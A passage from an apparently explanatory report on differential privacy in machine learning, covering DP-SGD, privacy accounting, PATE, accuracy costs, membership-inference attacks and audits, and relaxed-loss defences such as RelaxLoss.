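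Removing the first record would change the sum by (0.6, 0.8), a distance of 1, which is also the standard deviation of the noise. An attacker who knew everything else would have to distinguish two normal curves one standard deviation apart. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best test would detect the record 1.8% of the time when it was present. Without clipping, the curves would be five standard deviations apart and the test would detect it 97% of the time. With clipping and σ raised to 4, the detection rate would be 0.23%.

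Developers often clip gradients for reasons unrelated to privacy, but they usually clip the average, which doesn't limit any single record's share of it. A low clipping threshold C can distort the direction of the average gradient, while a high one requires more noise, because the noise is proportional to C. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. Larger batches reduce the noise in the average, since the noise in the sum stays the same while the number of gradients grows.

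### How the privacy loss adds up

Training takes thousands of steps, and each can reveal a little more about a record. The simplest way to bound the total privacy loss is to add up the ε and δ values of each step, so k steps that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private are (kε, kδ)-differentially private together. At ε = 0.01 per step, 10,000 steps would give a total ε of 100, which is too large to provide meaningful protection.

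This total is too pessimistic because it assumes that the noise helps the attacker at every step. In practice, some steps give misleading evidence, which partly cancels the rest. The advanced composition theorem takes advantage of this by allowing a small extra failure probability δ′. The total δ is then kδ + δ′, and

total ε = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ′))

For the same 10,000 steps, with δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the two terms are 1.0 and 4.8, so the total ε is 5.8 instead of 100. Kairouz and colleagues later derived the smallest total that can be proved from the ε and δ of each step.

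Random sampling reduces the cost further. In any one step, the batch leaves out a given record with probability 1 − q, and the outcome then has the same probability as if the record weren't in the dataset. With probability q, the batch includes the record, which can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^ε. Overall, and ignoring δ, the record can multiply it by at most

1 − q + qe^ε

If q is 1% and a step without sampling would have an ε of 1, this factor is 1.017, equivalent to an ε of 0.017. The reduction in ε depends on the attacker not knowing which batches contained the record.

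Abadi and colleagues combined sampling and composition in a method they called the moments accountant. It tracks the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probabilities with and without the record. Because it uses more of the distribution of this loss than a single ε and δ per step, it can prove a much smaller total. For q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, their totals were:

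| Passes through the data | Steps | ε, advanced composition | ε, moments accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 9.34 | 1.26 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 24.22 | 2.55 |

Both columns describe the same model trained with the same noise, and differ only in how tight the proof is. At 100 passes, the tighter proof lowers the proven cap on TPR at 0.1% FPR from almost 100% to 0.35%. For moderate values, ε is roughly proportional to q√T/σ, where T is the number of steps, so four times as many steps about doubles ε, as the last column shows.

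More recent accountants calculate the distribution of the privacy loss numerically and often prove an even smaller ε. But one pair of ε and δ is still an incomplete summary, because the same training run satisfies many pairs. Consider a single release with normally distributed noise and no sampling that satisfies ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. By a standard conversion formula, one record shifts the outcome by about 1.67 standard deviations. The best attack would then have a TPR of about 8% at 0.1% FPR and an accuracy of about 80%, well below the 99.97% that the single pair allows. The figures differ for sampled training, but one pair is still incomplete. A developer who publishes σ, q and the number of steps lets others calculate the full set of limits.

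The calculation also has to match how the code forms its batches. The standard proof assumes that each record enters each batch independently. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that many large-scale implementations instead shuffle the data and divide it into batches for efficiency. According to *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024), the usual add-or-remove comparison doesn't apply when batches have a fixed size and must cover the whole dataset. A developer who shuffles but reports the ε for independent sampling has therefore not proved that their code achieves it.

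### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is the same for every record, even an outlier with a huge gradient, because the definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets.

The guarantee also holds for every attacker, because the proof of the TPR limit does not depend on the attacker's computing power, reference models or method. It therefore covers LiRA, RMIA and attacks not yet invented. The attacker may have the model's parameters, and Abadi and colleagues also allow for one who controls all the other training records. The usual accounting covers an attacker who sees the noisy update from every step, although most attackers see only the finished model or its answers.

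This attacker is much stronger than a typical one. Sablayrolles and colleagues point out that differential privacy is necessary if the attacker knows every other record, but that a weaker condition is enough if the attacker has only general knowledge of them. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) proves that some procedures limit a weaker attacker to at most two correct guesses in three, yet don't satisfy ε-differential privacy for any finite ε. DP-SGD may therefore add more noise than is needed against a realistic attacker. However, the protection from a weaker condition depends on the defender being right about what the attacker doesn't know.

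The guarantee covers only the computations that the developer includes in the privacy analysis. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that developers can invalidate it by building a language model's vocabulary from the private text, or by using network layers that mix information between records. Trying many training settings on the private data and keeping the best one also adds to the privacy loss.

### Groups of related records

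The definition protects one record at a time, and a person may have several. For a group of k records, ε becomes kε and δ grows even faster. Suppose a patient has five X-rays in a dataset and the developer trains with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. For the five X-rays together, ε is 5, and the cap on TPR at 0.1% FPR rises from 0.27% to about 15%.

The usual remedy is user-level privacy, which treats all of a person's data as one record and limits the combined effect of that data on each update. This requires the developer to know which records belong to whom, which is especially difficult with text because one message may contain private details about several people.

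Records can also be related without belonging to the same person. Humphries and colleagues consider a model trained on patients from one hospital, with non-members from other hospitals. Each patient has little effect on the model, but it learns from all of them what is typical of that hospital, so an attacker can guess that a record is a member because it resembles the others. In the extreme case where all n training records are identical, the limit on the likelihood ratio is e^(nε) instead of e^ε.

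To test this, they split census records into two clusters, trained on one and took the non-members from the other. At ε = 1, differential privacy limits an attack's advantage to 0.46 if records are independent, but existing attacks came close to the maximum of 1. That split was artificial, but attacks also did better than on randomly mixed records when the members came from one of four heart-disease datasets and the non-members from the other three. The increase was smaller with a larger set of Texas hospital records.

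These results don't contradict the theorem, because the attacker is mostly detecting where the training data came from. Removing one patient's record would hardly change the attacker's guess about that patient. But the guess can still be right, and the patient may not care whether the attacker inferred it from their own record or their neighbours'.

### Adding a record or replacing one

Some researchers instead define neighbouring datasets as two datasets of the same size that differ in one record. Replacing a record can have up to twice the effect of removing one. In the DP-SGD example, removing the gradient (0.6, 0.8) moves the sum by 1, while replacing it with (−0.6, −0.8) moves the sum by 2. In general, a procedure that is (ε, δ)-differentially private for adding or removing a record is only (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-differentially private for replacing one. For DP-SGD, calculating the replacement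 guarantee directly usually gives a better bound than this conversion.

The relevant version depends on what the attacker wants to know. Adding or removing a record applies when the attacker wants to know whether someone's data was used at all. Replacing a record applies when the attacker already knows that a patient took part and wants to find out the diagnosis in their record. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, warn that most software libraries report the add-or-remove ε, which overstates the protection against the second attack.

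They demonstrated the difference by fine-tuning the last layer of an image model on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures. Half of the 2,500 training runs included a chosen record, and the other half included a substitute designed to be as distinguishable from it as possible. The measured leakage exceeded the add-or-remove ε when each batch contained a large share of the data, but it was consistent with the replacement ε. For a network trained from scratch on purchase records, the measured leakage did not exceed the add-or-remove ε when a record was substituted, but it did when the attacker could insert gradients directly into training.

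An ε of 8 can mean different levels of protection in two papers if one defines privacy by replacing a record and the other by adding or removing one. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) points out that one influential analysis of DP-SGD used replacement, while later ones use adding or removing, although the algorithm is the same. Humphries and colleagues also use replacement for their accuracy limit, since the training set in the original coin game has a fixed size.

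### PATE: learning from noisy votes

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) also gives a provable guarantee. In *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) add noise to votes rather than to gradients.

1. The developer divides the private data into separate parts and trains a "teacher" model on each in the ordinary way.
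2. The teachers vote on the label of a public, unlabelled record. The developer adds random noise to each label's vote count and keeps only the winning label.
3. After repeating this for a limited number of public records, the developer trains a "student" model on them and releases only the student.

Each private record belongs to one teacher, so it can change at most one vote. If 200 of 250 teachers vote for "7" and 50 vote for "1", noise of around 20 votes will almost never change the winner, and neither will one teacher's vote. Close votes reveal more, because a single teacher could decide them. Papernot and colleagues therefore took account of how strongly the teachers agreed when they calculated the privacy loss. For 100 labels on the MNIST digits, this gave an ε of 2.04, compared with 5.80 under general composition, and the student was 98% accurate.

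The privacy loss stops growing once the student has its labels, so users can query the student without limit and the developer can publish its parameters. PATE also works with any kind of teacher model, because its privacy proof depends only on the teachers' votes. But it needs public data similar to the private data, and enough private data to train many teachers on separate parts. Harder tasks may also need more labels. For photographs of house numbers, Papernot and colleagues used 1,000 labels, and ε rose to 8.19.

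## What DP-SGD costs, and how much it leaks in practice

DP-SGD lowers accuracy because it clips each record's gradient and adds noise to every update. The loss is small on easy tasks but severe on hard ones, especially when there are few training records. Models trained this way usually appear to leak far less than their ε allows, either because the proven bound is loose or because the attacks used to measure leakage are too weak.

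### Where the accuracy goes

Clipping biases the update because it shortens only the long gradients, which tend to come from records the model gets badly wrong. Suppose a model has a single parameter and the clipping norm C is 1. A batch contains nine ordinary records with a gradient of −0.5 each and one unusual record with a gradient of 9. The unclipped gradients add up to 4.5, so ordinary training would lower the parameter. After clipping, the unusual record contributes only 1, the total is −3.5, and the parameter rises instead. More data of the same kind would not help, because clipping would distort every batch the same way. Raising C to 9 would restore the direction but require nine times as much noise.

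The noise does most harm to patterns that few records share. Suppose the gradients of m similar records all point in the same direction throughout training. On average, a batch contains qm of these records, where q is the sampling rate, and after clipping they contribute at most qmC to the sum. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of σC. Over T steps, the contributions add up to at most TqmC, while the noise partly cancels itself out and grows only to σC√T. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore at most

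m × q√T/σ

The ratio q√T/σ is 0.25 when q is 1%, σ is 4 and T is 10,000 steps. Abadi and colleagues proved an ε of 1.26 for this setting. A single record can then shift the model by at most a quarter of a standard deviation of the noise, which is why an attacker struggles to detect it. Forty similar records can shift it by ten standard deviations, so the model can learn what they have in common. Four similar records can shift it by only one, so the noise may drown out their pattern, whether they share a typing error or a rare disease.

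The factor q√T/σ also roughly determines ε, so a developer can't strengthen the signal from a small group without weakening the protection of each person in it.

Without protection, models also leak the most about records from small groups. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (August 2026) coloured handwritten digits so that a quarter of each class had an unusual colour, then measured how much a trained model revealed about one added record, on the same scale as ε. The leakage was 1.145 when the record had the minority colour and 0.043 when it had the majority colour.

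### Accuracy at a given epsilon

CIFAR-10 is the usual yardstick for private image classifiers. By 2022, the best accuracy without any public data was about 60% at an ε of around 1, and getting above 80% took an ε of around 8. Models trained without privacy exceed 99%. The experiments in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* give newer figures for several tasks, all for models trained from scratch with δ at 10⁻⁵:

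| ε | MNIST digits | Purchase records, 100 classes | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, 16-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 74.5% | 32.8% | 52.5% |
| 4 | 98.4% | 84.1% | 59.3% | 61.8% |
| 6 | 98.5% | 86.9% | 66.9% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 98.6% | 87.1% | 69.6% | 70.1% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 71.2% | 71.4% |

Lowering ε from 10 to 2 reduces accuracy on MNIST by about one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it reduces accuracy by 19 points with the 16-layer network and 38 with the small one.

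These CIFAR-10 figures are below the best that DP-SGD can do. A similar network from 2022 reached 79.5% accuracy at ε = 8, about nine points more. Its developers used larger batches and augmentation multiplicity, which averages the gradients of several altered copies of an image before clipping. The 2026 experiments used smaller batches and mostly skipped the copies, largely to save computation. The copies don't help in every set-up, though. With four per image, the small network reached 68.4% at ε = 8, slightly less than without them.

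The table also doesn't show that DP-SGD narrows the gap between training and test accuracy mainly by making the model less accurate on its training data. At ε = 10, the 16-layer network was right on 73.9% of its training images and 71.4% of new ones, a gap of 2.5 points. At ε = 2, the gap was 0.6 points. The undefended CIFAR-10 classifier that Khalil and colleagues attacked had a gap of 12 points, but it was right on 88% of new images.

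Starting from a model already trained on public data can recover much of the accuracy lost to DP-SGD. The public stage needs no clipping or noise, and private training then only has to adapt features the model has already learned. The developer can also restrict private training to the last layer or a small adapter, which means adding noise to far fewer parameters. However, the privacy guarantee doesn't cover people whose data was in the public collection, which matters if "public" only means that someone could download it.

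### What it costs in computing

DP-SGD clips each record's gradient separately, which takes extra memory or time because ordinary training never has to store those gradients. For a model with 100 million parameters, each gradient takes up 0.4 gigabytes at four bytes per value, so storing all the gradients for a batch of 4,096 records at once would take 1.6 terabytes. The software can instead process a few records at a time and add their clipped gradients to a running total, which saves memory but takes longer. In Khalil and colleagues' test on purchase data, DP-SGD roughly tripled the training time.

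Large batches reduce the effect of the noise that DP-SGD adds, but each step takes more computation. A developer with little computing power may therefore get a less accurate model at the same ε.

DP-SGD also rules out some standard components. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales each record using statistics from the rest of its batch, so one record can affect the gradients of the others, and clipping no longer limits that record's influence. Developers have to replace batch normalisation with a method that treats each record separately.

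### The NIST genomics exercise

Most tests of DP-SGD come from researchers who chose their own data and attacks. In a 2025 exercise, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave several teams of attackers the same models. The models came from federated learning, in which several organisations (the clients) each train a copy of a model on their own records, and a central server combines the copies. The models predicted a soybean's seed colour, one of four, from 125,767 gene variants. For each of 73 test records, the attackers had to work out which of four clients, if any, had trained on it.

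*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) presents the entry that scored highest against the undefended models and those with an ε of 200. The attacker controls the server, can query every client's model, and has one dishonest client's help. The attack trains seven simple models to recognise members from the target's predictions. A final classifier, trained on the dishonest client's known members, combines the seven models' scores with the target's loss.

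| | No privacy | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy on 73 records (chance is about 26%) | 53.4% | 38.4% | 24.7% |
| Members found at 1% FPR, combined attack | 6 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Members found at 1% FPR, simplified LiRA | 12 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Accuracy of the federated model | about 93% | 80–85% | 16–47% |

At ε = 10 the attack did no better than chance, but the model was close to useless on a task where guessing one of four colours at random would be right 25% of the time. At ε = 200 the model kept most of its accuracy, but the attack still found some members. Accuracy was 83–85% when clients made one or five passes through their data between exchanges, and 79.8% when they made twenty.

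The formal guarantee at ε = 200 is empty, since e²⁰⁰ has 87 digits. Even so, with the noise added, the simplified LiRA found none of the 13 members, compared with 12 in the undefended model. A defender who ran only that test would have concluded that the model was safe, but the combined attack shows that it wasn't.

These numbers are rough, since each of the 13 members changes the true-positive rate by nearly eight points. All 13 belonged to the dishonest client. On the 73 test records, the combined attack's lead over the next-best entry at ε = 200 was small enough to be due to chance. The last row comes from de Carvalho Bertoli's own simulation of the training process, so the accuracy and attack figures describe different models. The private models also used a different optimiser and normalisation method from the undefended one, so noise may not explain the whole difference in leakage.

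The task is also unusually hard for DP-SGD because it has over a hundred thousand inputs and very few records. In a small dataset, each record makes up a larger share of every batch, and any given pattern appears in few records. The poor accuracy at ε = 10 is therefore weak evidence of how DP-SGD would perform with a million patients, but many medical datasets are closer in size to the soybean one.

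### Diffusion and language models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) tested DP-SGD on a diffusion model trained on 1,000 photographs of celebrities. No person appeared among both the members and the non-members, since an attack could otherwise succeed by recognising a face. Without privacy, five attacks had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.87 and identified 10–22% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. With ε at 1, 4 or 10, every AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.53, and no attack identified more than 1.8% of members.

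The strength of the noise made no consistent difference. Attacks did about as badly at ε = 10, where the guarantee would allow almost perfect detection, as at ε = 1. The evidence is too limited to support Do and Alabi's conclusion that DP-SGD is a complete defence for diffusion models, because all five attacks apply the same threshold to every image. A reference-based attack might still find a few unusual members.

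DP-SGD lowers image quality. *Adaptive Diffusion Freezing* (Guo, Han and Wu, 2026) compared it with the paper's own defence, ADF, using FID, a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images. At the same level of protection, DP-SGD produced a worse FID than ADF. Training also took longer with DP-SGD than with ADF, and the model's half-finished images were much blurrier than those of an undefended model.

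ADF relies on diffusion models learning a separate task at each noise level. The developer divides the training images into subsets, trains briefly, and records how fast the loss on each subset falls at each level. During the main training run, ADF leaves out some subsets at some levels, choosing first those where the loss fell fastest, since a fast fall suggests memorisation. Every image is still used at other levels. Across several random divisions of the data, the average FID was 17.2, slightly better than the undefended model's 18.2.

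ADF's protection, however, is partial and has no mathematical proof. When Guo and colleagues gave an attacker the list of omissions, the attack improved but was still weaker than against an undefended model. On Stable Diffusion 3, a large image generator that they fine-tuned, ADF lowered the strongest attack's AUC only from 0.682 to 0.653.

A diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden words using the context on both sides, so an attacker can test it on the same passage in many ways. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this to build an attack called SAMA, described in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-Tuned Diffusion Language Models*. SAMA hides between 5% and 50% of the words in a passage, in many combinations, and counts how often the fine-tuned model predicts them better than the original model does. On scientific papers, it had an AUC of 0.850, compared with 0.597 for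 the best earlier attack, and found 17.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Differential privacy would rule out that result for any ε below about 2.9, the natural logarithm of 17.8%/1%. At ε = 1, no attack could find more than 2.7% of members at that false-positive rate. Plain low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small adapter, does not guarantee such a limit. It reduces the number of parameters that can change, but one passage can still have a large effect on them. The two methods work well together because only the adapter's gradients then need clipping and added noise.

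### Auditing: measuring epsilon from below

The proof gives an upper limit on leakage, and an attack can supply a lower one. If an attack succeeds more often than some value of ε would allow, the true ε must be higher. Rearranging the TPR limit gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

Researchers call this kind of test a privacy audit, and it usually works as follows.

1. The auditor prepares a canary, a record that should be easy to detect, such as a blank image or a photograph with the wrong label.
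2. The auditor trains several hundred models, half of them with the canary in the training data.
3. The auditor computes the loss of each model on the canary and guesses that the model trained on it if the loss is below a threshold.
4. The auditor puts the resulting TPR and FPR into the formula, after allowing for chance.

Suppose the auditor trains 200 models with the canary and 200 without it, and the attack flags 60 of the first group (30%) and 2 of the second (1%). The logarithm of the ratio of these rates is 3.4. But the true detection rate could be as low as 23.7% and the true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%, so the audit can certify only that ε is at least 1.9, with 95% confidence.

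Allowing for chance in this way limits the ε that an audit can certify. Even if the attack made no mistakes on all 400 models, the audit would certify an ε of only about 4. Certifying an ε of 8 would take about 11,000 models of each kind, even with a perfect attack. An audit result for a model with a proven ε of 8 or 10 may therefore be low only because the auditor used too few models.

Auditors often get around this with two shortcuts. They assume that the attack's scores follow two normal curves, which lets them extrapolate from the error rates they can measure to those they can't. They also choose the best threshold using the same models on which they measure the attack's success, which makes the attack look better than it is. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* gives two counterexamples to the normal-curve assumption, one for random batches and one for an attacker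 who sees only the final result. The paper uses both shortcuts in its main results to match earlier work, but also reports stricter figures.

For models with a proven ε of 10, their audits with 400 models gave:

| Canary | Measured ε, MNIST | Measured ε, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Image altered until the model mistakes it for another class | 3.03 | 1.14 |
| Ordinary image with a wrong label | 2.45 | 0.47 |
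| Image made from the pattern that varies least in the data | 3.46 | 2.93 |

The choice of canary changes the CIFAR-10 result by a factor of six, although the training procedure and the proof are the same. The statistical method matters as much. With a blank image as the canary and 1,000 MNIST models, assuming a normal curve and choosing the threshold on the same models used to measure ε gave a value of 4.01. Dropping that assumption and setting aside half of the models to choose the threshold lowered it to 0.89.

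Audits also take a lot of computation. Each of these audits ran for 5 to 30 hours on 5 to 20 high-end graphics processors. A less demanding method needs only one training run. The auditor randomly includes or leaves out each of several hundred canaries, then guesses which ones were in the training data. With 500 mislabelled images as canaries on CIFAR-10, this method measured an ε of just 0.20.

Earlier audits measured values much closer to the proven ε, within about 30% of it. Some assumed an attacker who could insert any gradient into training, which someone who only contributes a photograph can't do. Others gave the attacker access only to the finished model, and at least one used an ordinary planted image. These earlier audits relied on the same statistical shortcuts, so their results are less certain than they look, but they suggest that nobody will prove a much smaller ε that holds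 for every dataset and attacker.

### Why a large epsilon can stop a realistic attacker

Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, argue that a large ε can still protect against realistic attackers because they don't know the other training records, which then act as additional noise.

For example, suppose a developer publishes the sum of some numbers with added noise, and one person's record raises the sum by 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, the record shifts the result by 1.67 standard deviations, as in the earlier example with an ε of 8. An attacker who knows all the other numbers can subtract them and, about 80% of the time, guess correctly whether the record was included. Now suppose the attacker doesn't know the other numbers, and their sum follows a normal curve with a standard deviation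 of 5. The combined standard deviation is √(0.6² + 5²), or about 5.04, so the record shifts the result by only 0.2 standard deviations. The best attack then guesses correctly about 54% of the time.

Lowy and colleagues turn this idea into a definition called practical membership privacy. The attacker knows a pool of 2n records and that the developer drew n of them at random for training, but not which ones. A second parameter, written here as ε̃, limits how much any one record's membership can change the probability of an outcome, averaged over the possible choices of the other records. The usual limit on an attacker's accuracy then applies with ε̃ in place of ε. Every differentially private procedure has an ε̃ no larger than its ε, and it can be much smaller. One of their examples uses the exponential mechanism, which picks an option from a list at random and favours those with a low loss.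 For some pools, an ε of 7.5 gives an ε̃ of 0.1, which lowers the limit on the attacker's accuracy from 99.9% to 52.5%.

They also ran simulations to separate two reasons for the difference. In one, the general guarantee had an ε of about 28.5. For an attacker who knew all the other records in that particular pool, ε fell to 5 because the data were far from the worst case. For an attacker who knew only the pool, it was 2.14. Most of the drop came from the data, and the rest came from the attacker's ignorance. Even at the lowest value, the limit on the attacker's accuracy was 89%, so the guaranteed protection was not strong.

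The simulations used training sets of six records, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of records, and the task was to pick a central point instead of training a neural network. They show that a large ε can be harmless, but a developer can't use them to determine whether an ε of 8 is harmless in a particular case. The definition also assumes a random draw from the pool. If the attacker knows that all the patients came from one hospital, or has a list of most of them, the other records provide less protection.

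### Loose proofs or weak attacks

If the proof is loose, a developer could reasonably accept an ε of 8 or 10 to keep the model accurate. It probably is loose for most real attackers, who can only query the finished model and know far less about the training data than the proof allows for. The developer can help limit attackers to querying the finished model by calculating all the gradients itself and keeping intermediate versions private.

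If the attacks are weak, the same low measurements are falsely reassuring. The NIST exercise supports this view, since one attack found members whom another had missed completely. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* also supports it, with an experiment that modified DP-SGD to discard the records with the largest gradients after each pass through the data. The paper proves that this filter leaves the ε guarantee unchanged. For a blank canary on MNIST with a proven ε of 10, the filter reduced the measured ε from 3.71 to 0 with 400 models, and accuracy on new images fell by less than one point.

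Despite that apparently large gain in privacy, the filter can also increase leakage. The researchers showed this with an attack designed for the filter, using two groups of canaries that push the model in opposite directions and normally cancel out. The filter removed one group and exposed the other, which raised the measured ε for the canaries as a group from 4.43 to 27.26. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the limit for a group is many times the limit for one record. The attack required direct control over gradients, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it with ordinary inputs. The filter also discarded minority examples at a higher rate. When 5% of the digits in each class had the unusual colour, it discarded more than a fifth of those digits and less than 1% of the rest.

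Both explanations are probably partly right. The proven bound overestimates the leakage to an attacker who can only send queries, and current audits miss some of what such an attacker could learn. An audit is most useful for finding mistakes, because a measured ε above the proven one means the code or the proof is wrong. A low measured ε is weaker evidence, because a better attack could reveal more leakage after the developer has released the model and can no longer add noise.

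## Relaxed loss: training that stops short of zero loss

DP-SGD protects members by adding noise to training, which lowers accuracy. A simpler approach is to change the training target. Ordinary training pushes the loss on members towards zero, which the loss on new records can't reach, and attackers can use the difference to identify members. A relaxed loss sets a target above zero that new records can also reach. The change takes a few lines of code and adds almost nothing to training time. However, there is no proof that it protects members, and it works much better against an attacker who uses one threshold for all records than against one who adapts to the defence or compares the model with reference models.

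### Flooding, label smoothing and the confidence penalty

The idea of a floor under the training loss comes from research on accuracy. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, proposed a method called flooding. It replaces the training loss J with

|J − b| + b

where b is a "flood level" that the developer chooses. While J is above b, this equals J and training proceeds as usual. When J falls below b, the gradient changes sign, so the next step raises the loss. With b at 0.1, for example, a batch loss of 0.06 becomes a flooded loss of 0.14, and the model can only reduce that by doing slightly worse on the batch. The training loss therefore hovers around b.

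Flooding improved accuracy in some set-ups. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on new images from 88.05% to 89.61% when training also used altered copies of the images and a falling learning rate. Without those two techniques, accuracy stayed at about 75%. But the flood levels were too low to hide membership well. On real datasets, Ishida and colleagues tried levels only up to 0.1, which corresponds to a typical confidence of about 90%, and at the best level the model often still classified every training record correctly. The accuracy gap between training data and new data therefore remained, and so did the leak it causes.

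Label smoothing changes the labels instead. With C possible labels and a smoothing weight s, the target probability is 1 − s + s/C for the correct label and s/C for each of the others. With ten labels and s at 0.2, the targets are 82% and 2%.

The confidence penalty rewards uncertainty without changing the labels. It subtracts c × H from the loss, where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and c sets the strength of the penalty. With two labels and c at 1, the penalised loss is lowest when the model assigns the correct label a probability of 78%. With c at 0.1, that probability rises to 99.995%, so a weak penalty leaves members with a loss close to zero.

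Both methods make a model less confident, but label smoothing can make members easier to find. *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) reports that smoothing improved the accuracy of two image networks but made all three attacks more precise. *Membership-Doctor* (2022) found that smoothing raised attack accuracy on almost all the datasets it tested. It attributes this to the smoothed model learning to divide the leftover probability evenly among the wrong labels, which it does more exactly for members. For example, a model might give two photographs 82% on the correct label, so their losses are identical. If it gives the first exactly 2% on each wrong label and the second 14% on one of them, the first is more likely to be a member.

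*Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) reports that label smoothing raised an attack's true-positive rate from 3.87% to 5.61% on Texas100, a set of hospital records with 100 classes. The paper's defence, HAMP, uses much softer labels, with about nine times the entropy on average, and leaked far less. The amount of smoothing may matter, but HAMP also adds an entropy term to the loss and alters the model's outputs, so the difference can't be attributed to the labels alone.

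### How RelaxLoss trains a model

Chen, Yu and Fritz (2022), in *RelaxLoss*, turned the loss floor into a privacy defence. The developer chooses a target loss α. For each batch, the algorithm computes the average cross-entropy loss and takes one of three steps:

1. If the average is at least α, it takes an ordinary gradient descent step, which lowers the loss.
2. If the average is below α and the current pass through the data has an even number, it takes a gradient ascent step, which moves the parameters the opposite way and raises the loss.
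3. If the average is below α and the pass has an odd number, it flattens the model's predictions. It gives each record a temporary label that keeps the current probability of the correct label and divides the rest equally among the wrong ones, then takes a descent step towards those labels.

The first two steps are the same as in flooding, but with a much higher floor. In the main experiments, α ranged from 0.2 to 3. The third step is meant to preserve accuracy, because at a high loss the model can easily give a wrong label a higher probability than the correct one.

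Suppose α is 1.0 and a batch contains two records, each with four possible labels. For simplicity, suppose also that the ascent step changes each record's raw scores (the numbers the model converts into probabilities) independently, by 0.2 times the difference between the prediction and the label.

| | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, correct label first | 90%, 8%, 1%, 1% | 30%, 60%, 5%, 5% |
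| Loss | 0.105 | 1.204 |
| Loss after an ascent step | 0.109 | 1.382 |
| Temporary label in a flattening step | 90%, 3.3%, 3.3%, 3.3% | 30%, 23.3%, 23.3%, 23.3% |

The average loss is 0.65, below the target. On an even pass, ascent raises the average to 0.75. On an odd pass, flattening pulls the predictions towards the temporary labels. If the predictions matched those labels, record B would have the same loss as before but would be classified correctly, because the true class's 30% would now exceed the 23.3% for each other class.

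When the remaining probability is spread evenly over the wrong labels, the correct label wins if its probability is above 1/C, where C is the number of classes. A model can therefore be useful even when its target loss looks far too high. On CIFAR-100, Chen and colleagues set the target, α, to 3 for one network, which corresponds to a confidence of about 5% in the correct label. Spreading the other 95% evenly over the 99 wrong labels gives each less than 1%.

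The RelaxLoss paper adapted the flattening step to the data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it flattened only wrong predictions, and on tabular data it also capped the correct class's probability in the temporary label at 30%. Flattening alone did little on CIFAR-100, but adding it to gradient ascent improved accuracy across most levels of protection.

### Why a wider spread of losses might help

In the example, ascent raised record B's loss by 0.18 and record A's by less than 0.004, so the two losses moved further apart. Chen and colleagues argue that this happens in general. If ℓ is a record's loss and Δ is the amount by which ascent changes it, then

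Var(ℓ + Δ) = Var(ℓ) + Var(Δ) + 2 Cov(ℓ, Δ)

The variance must rise if the covariance is positive, meaning that the loss tends to increase more for records where it is already higher. That is plausible for cross-entropy, because its gradient shrinks as the prediction approaches the label.

The full derivation is less convincing because it relies on two assumptions that can't both be exactly true within a batch. One is that the gradients point in similar directions and have the same length, and the other is that gradients are longer for records with a higher loss. The theorem also covers only the ascent steps. By the same reasoning, descent usually pulls the losses together again, so the net effect has to be measured experimentally.

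On CIFAR-10, the spread of members' losses grew. A loss-threshold attack had an AUC of 0.84 against an ordinary model, 0.67 against a RelaxLoss model with α at 0.5, and 0.57 with α at 1.0. Across models trained with different defences, the variance of the training loss had a correlation of −0.85 with attack AUC. But RelaxLoss also narrows the gap in average loss, so this correlation can't show how much of the protection comes from the spread.

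Chen and colleagues also give an upper limit on the attack's AUC:

AUC ≤ ½ + D − D²/2

Here D is the total variation distance between the distributions of member and non-member losses. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of losses. If D is 0.1, the AUC can't exceed 0.595. RelaxLoss provably lowers an upper bound on D if the losses are normally distributed. The limit on AUC applies to an attacker who judges every record by its loss alone, not to one who knows what loss to expect for a particular record.

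### What the original experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested RelaxLoss on seven models and five datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CH-MNIST (tissue images from bowel cancer patients), Texas100 and Purchase100 (shopping records). The training sets were small, with 12,000 images for each CIFAR task and 1,000 for CH-MNIST. For each model, they chose the α that gave the most protection without lowering accuracy on new data.

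The attacks used the loss, entropy, modified entropy, a neural network or the size of the model's gradients. In the main test, the attackers tuned their thresholds on undefended models. Most of the attacks scored 50.0% against RelaxLoss, and none scored above 53.0%. These scores are weaker evidence of protection than they appear, because RelaxLoss shifts all the losses, so the old thresholds often put every record on the same side. An attacker who labels every record a non-member is right exactly half the time, however much the model leaks.

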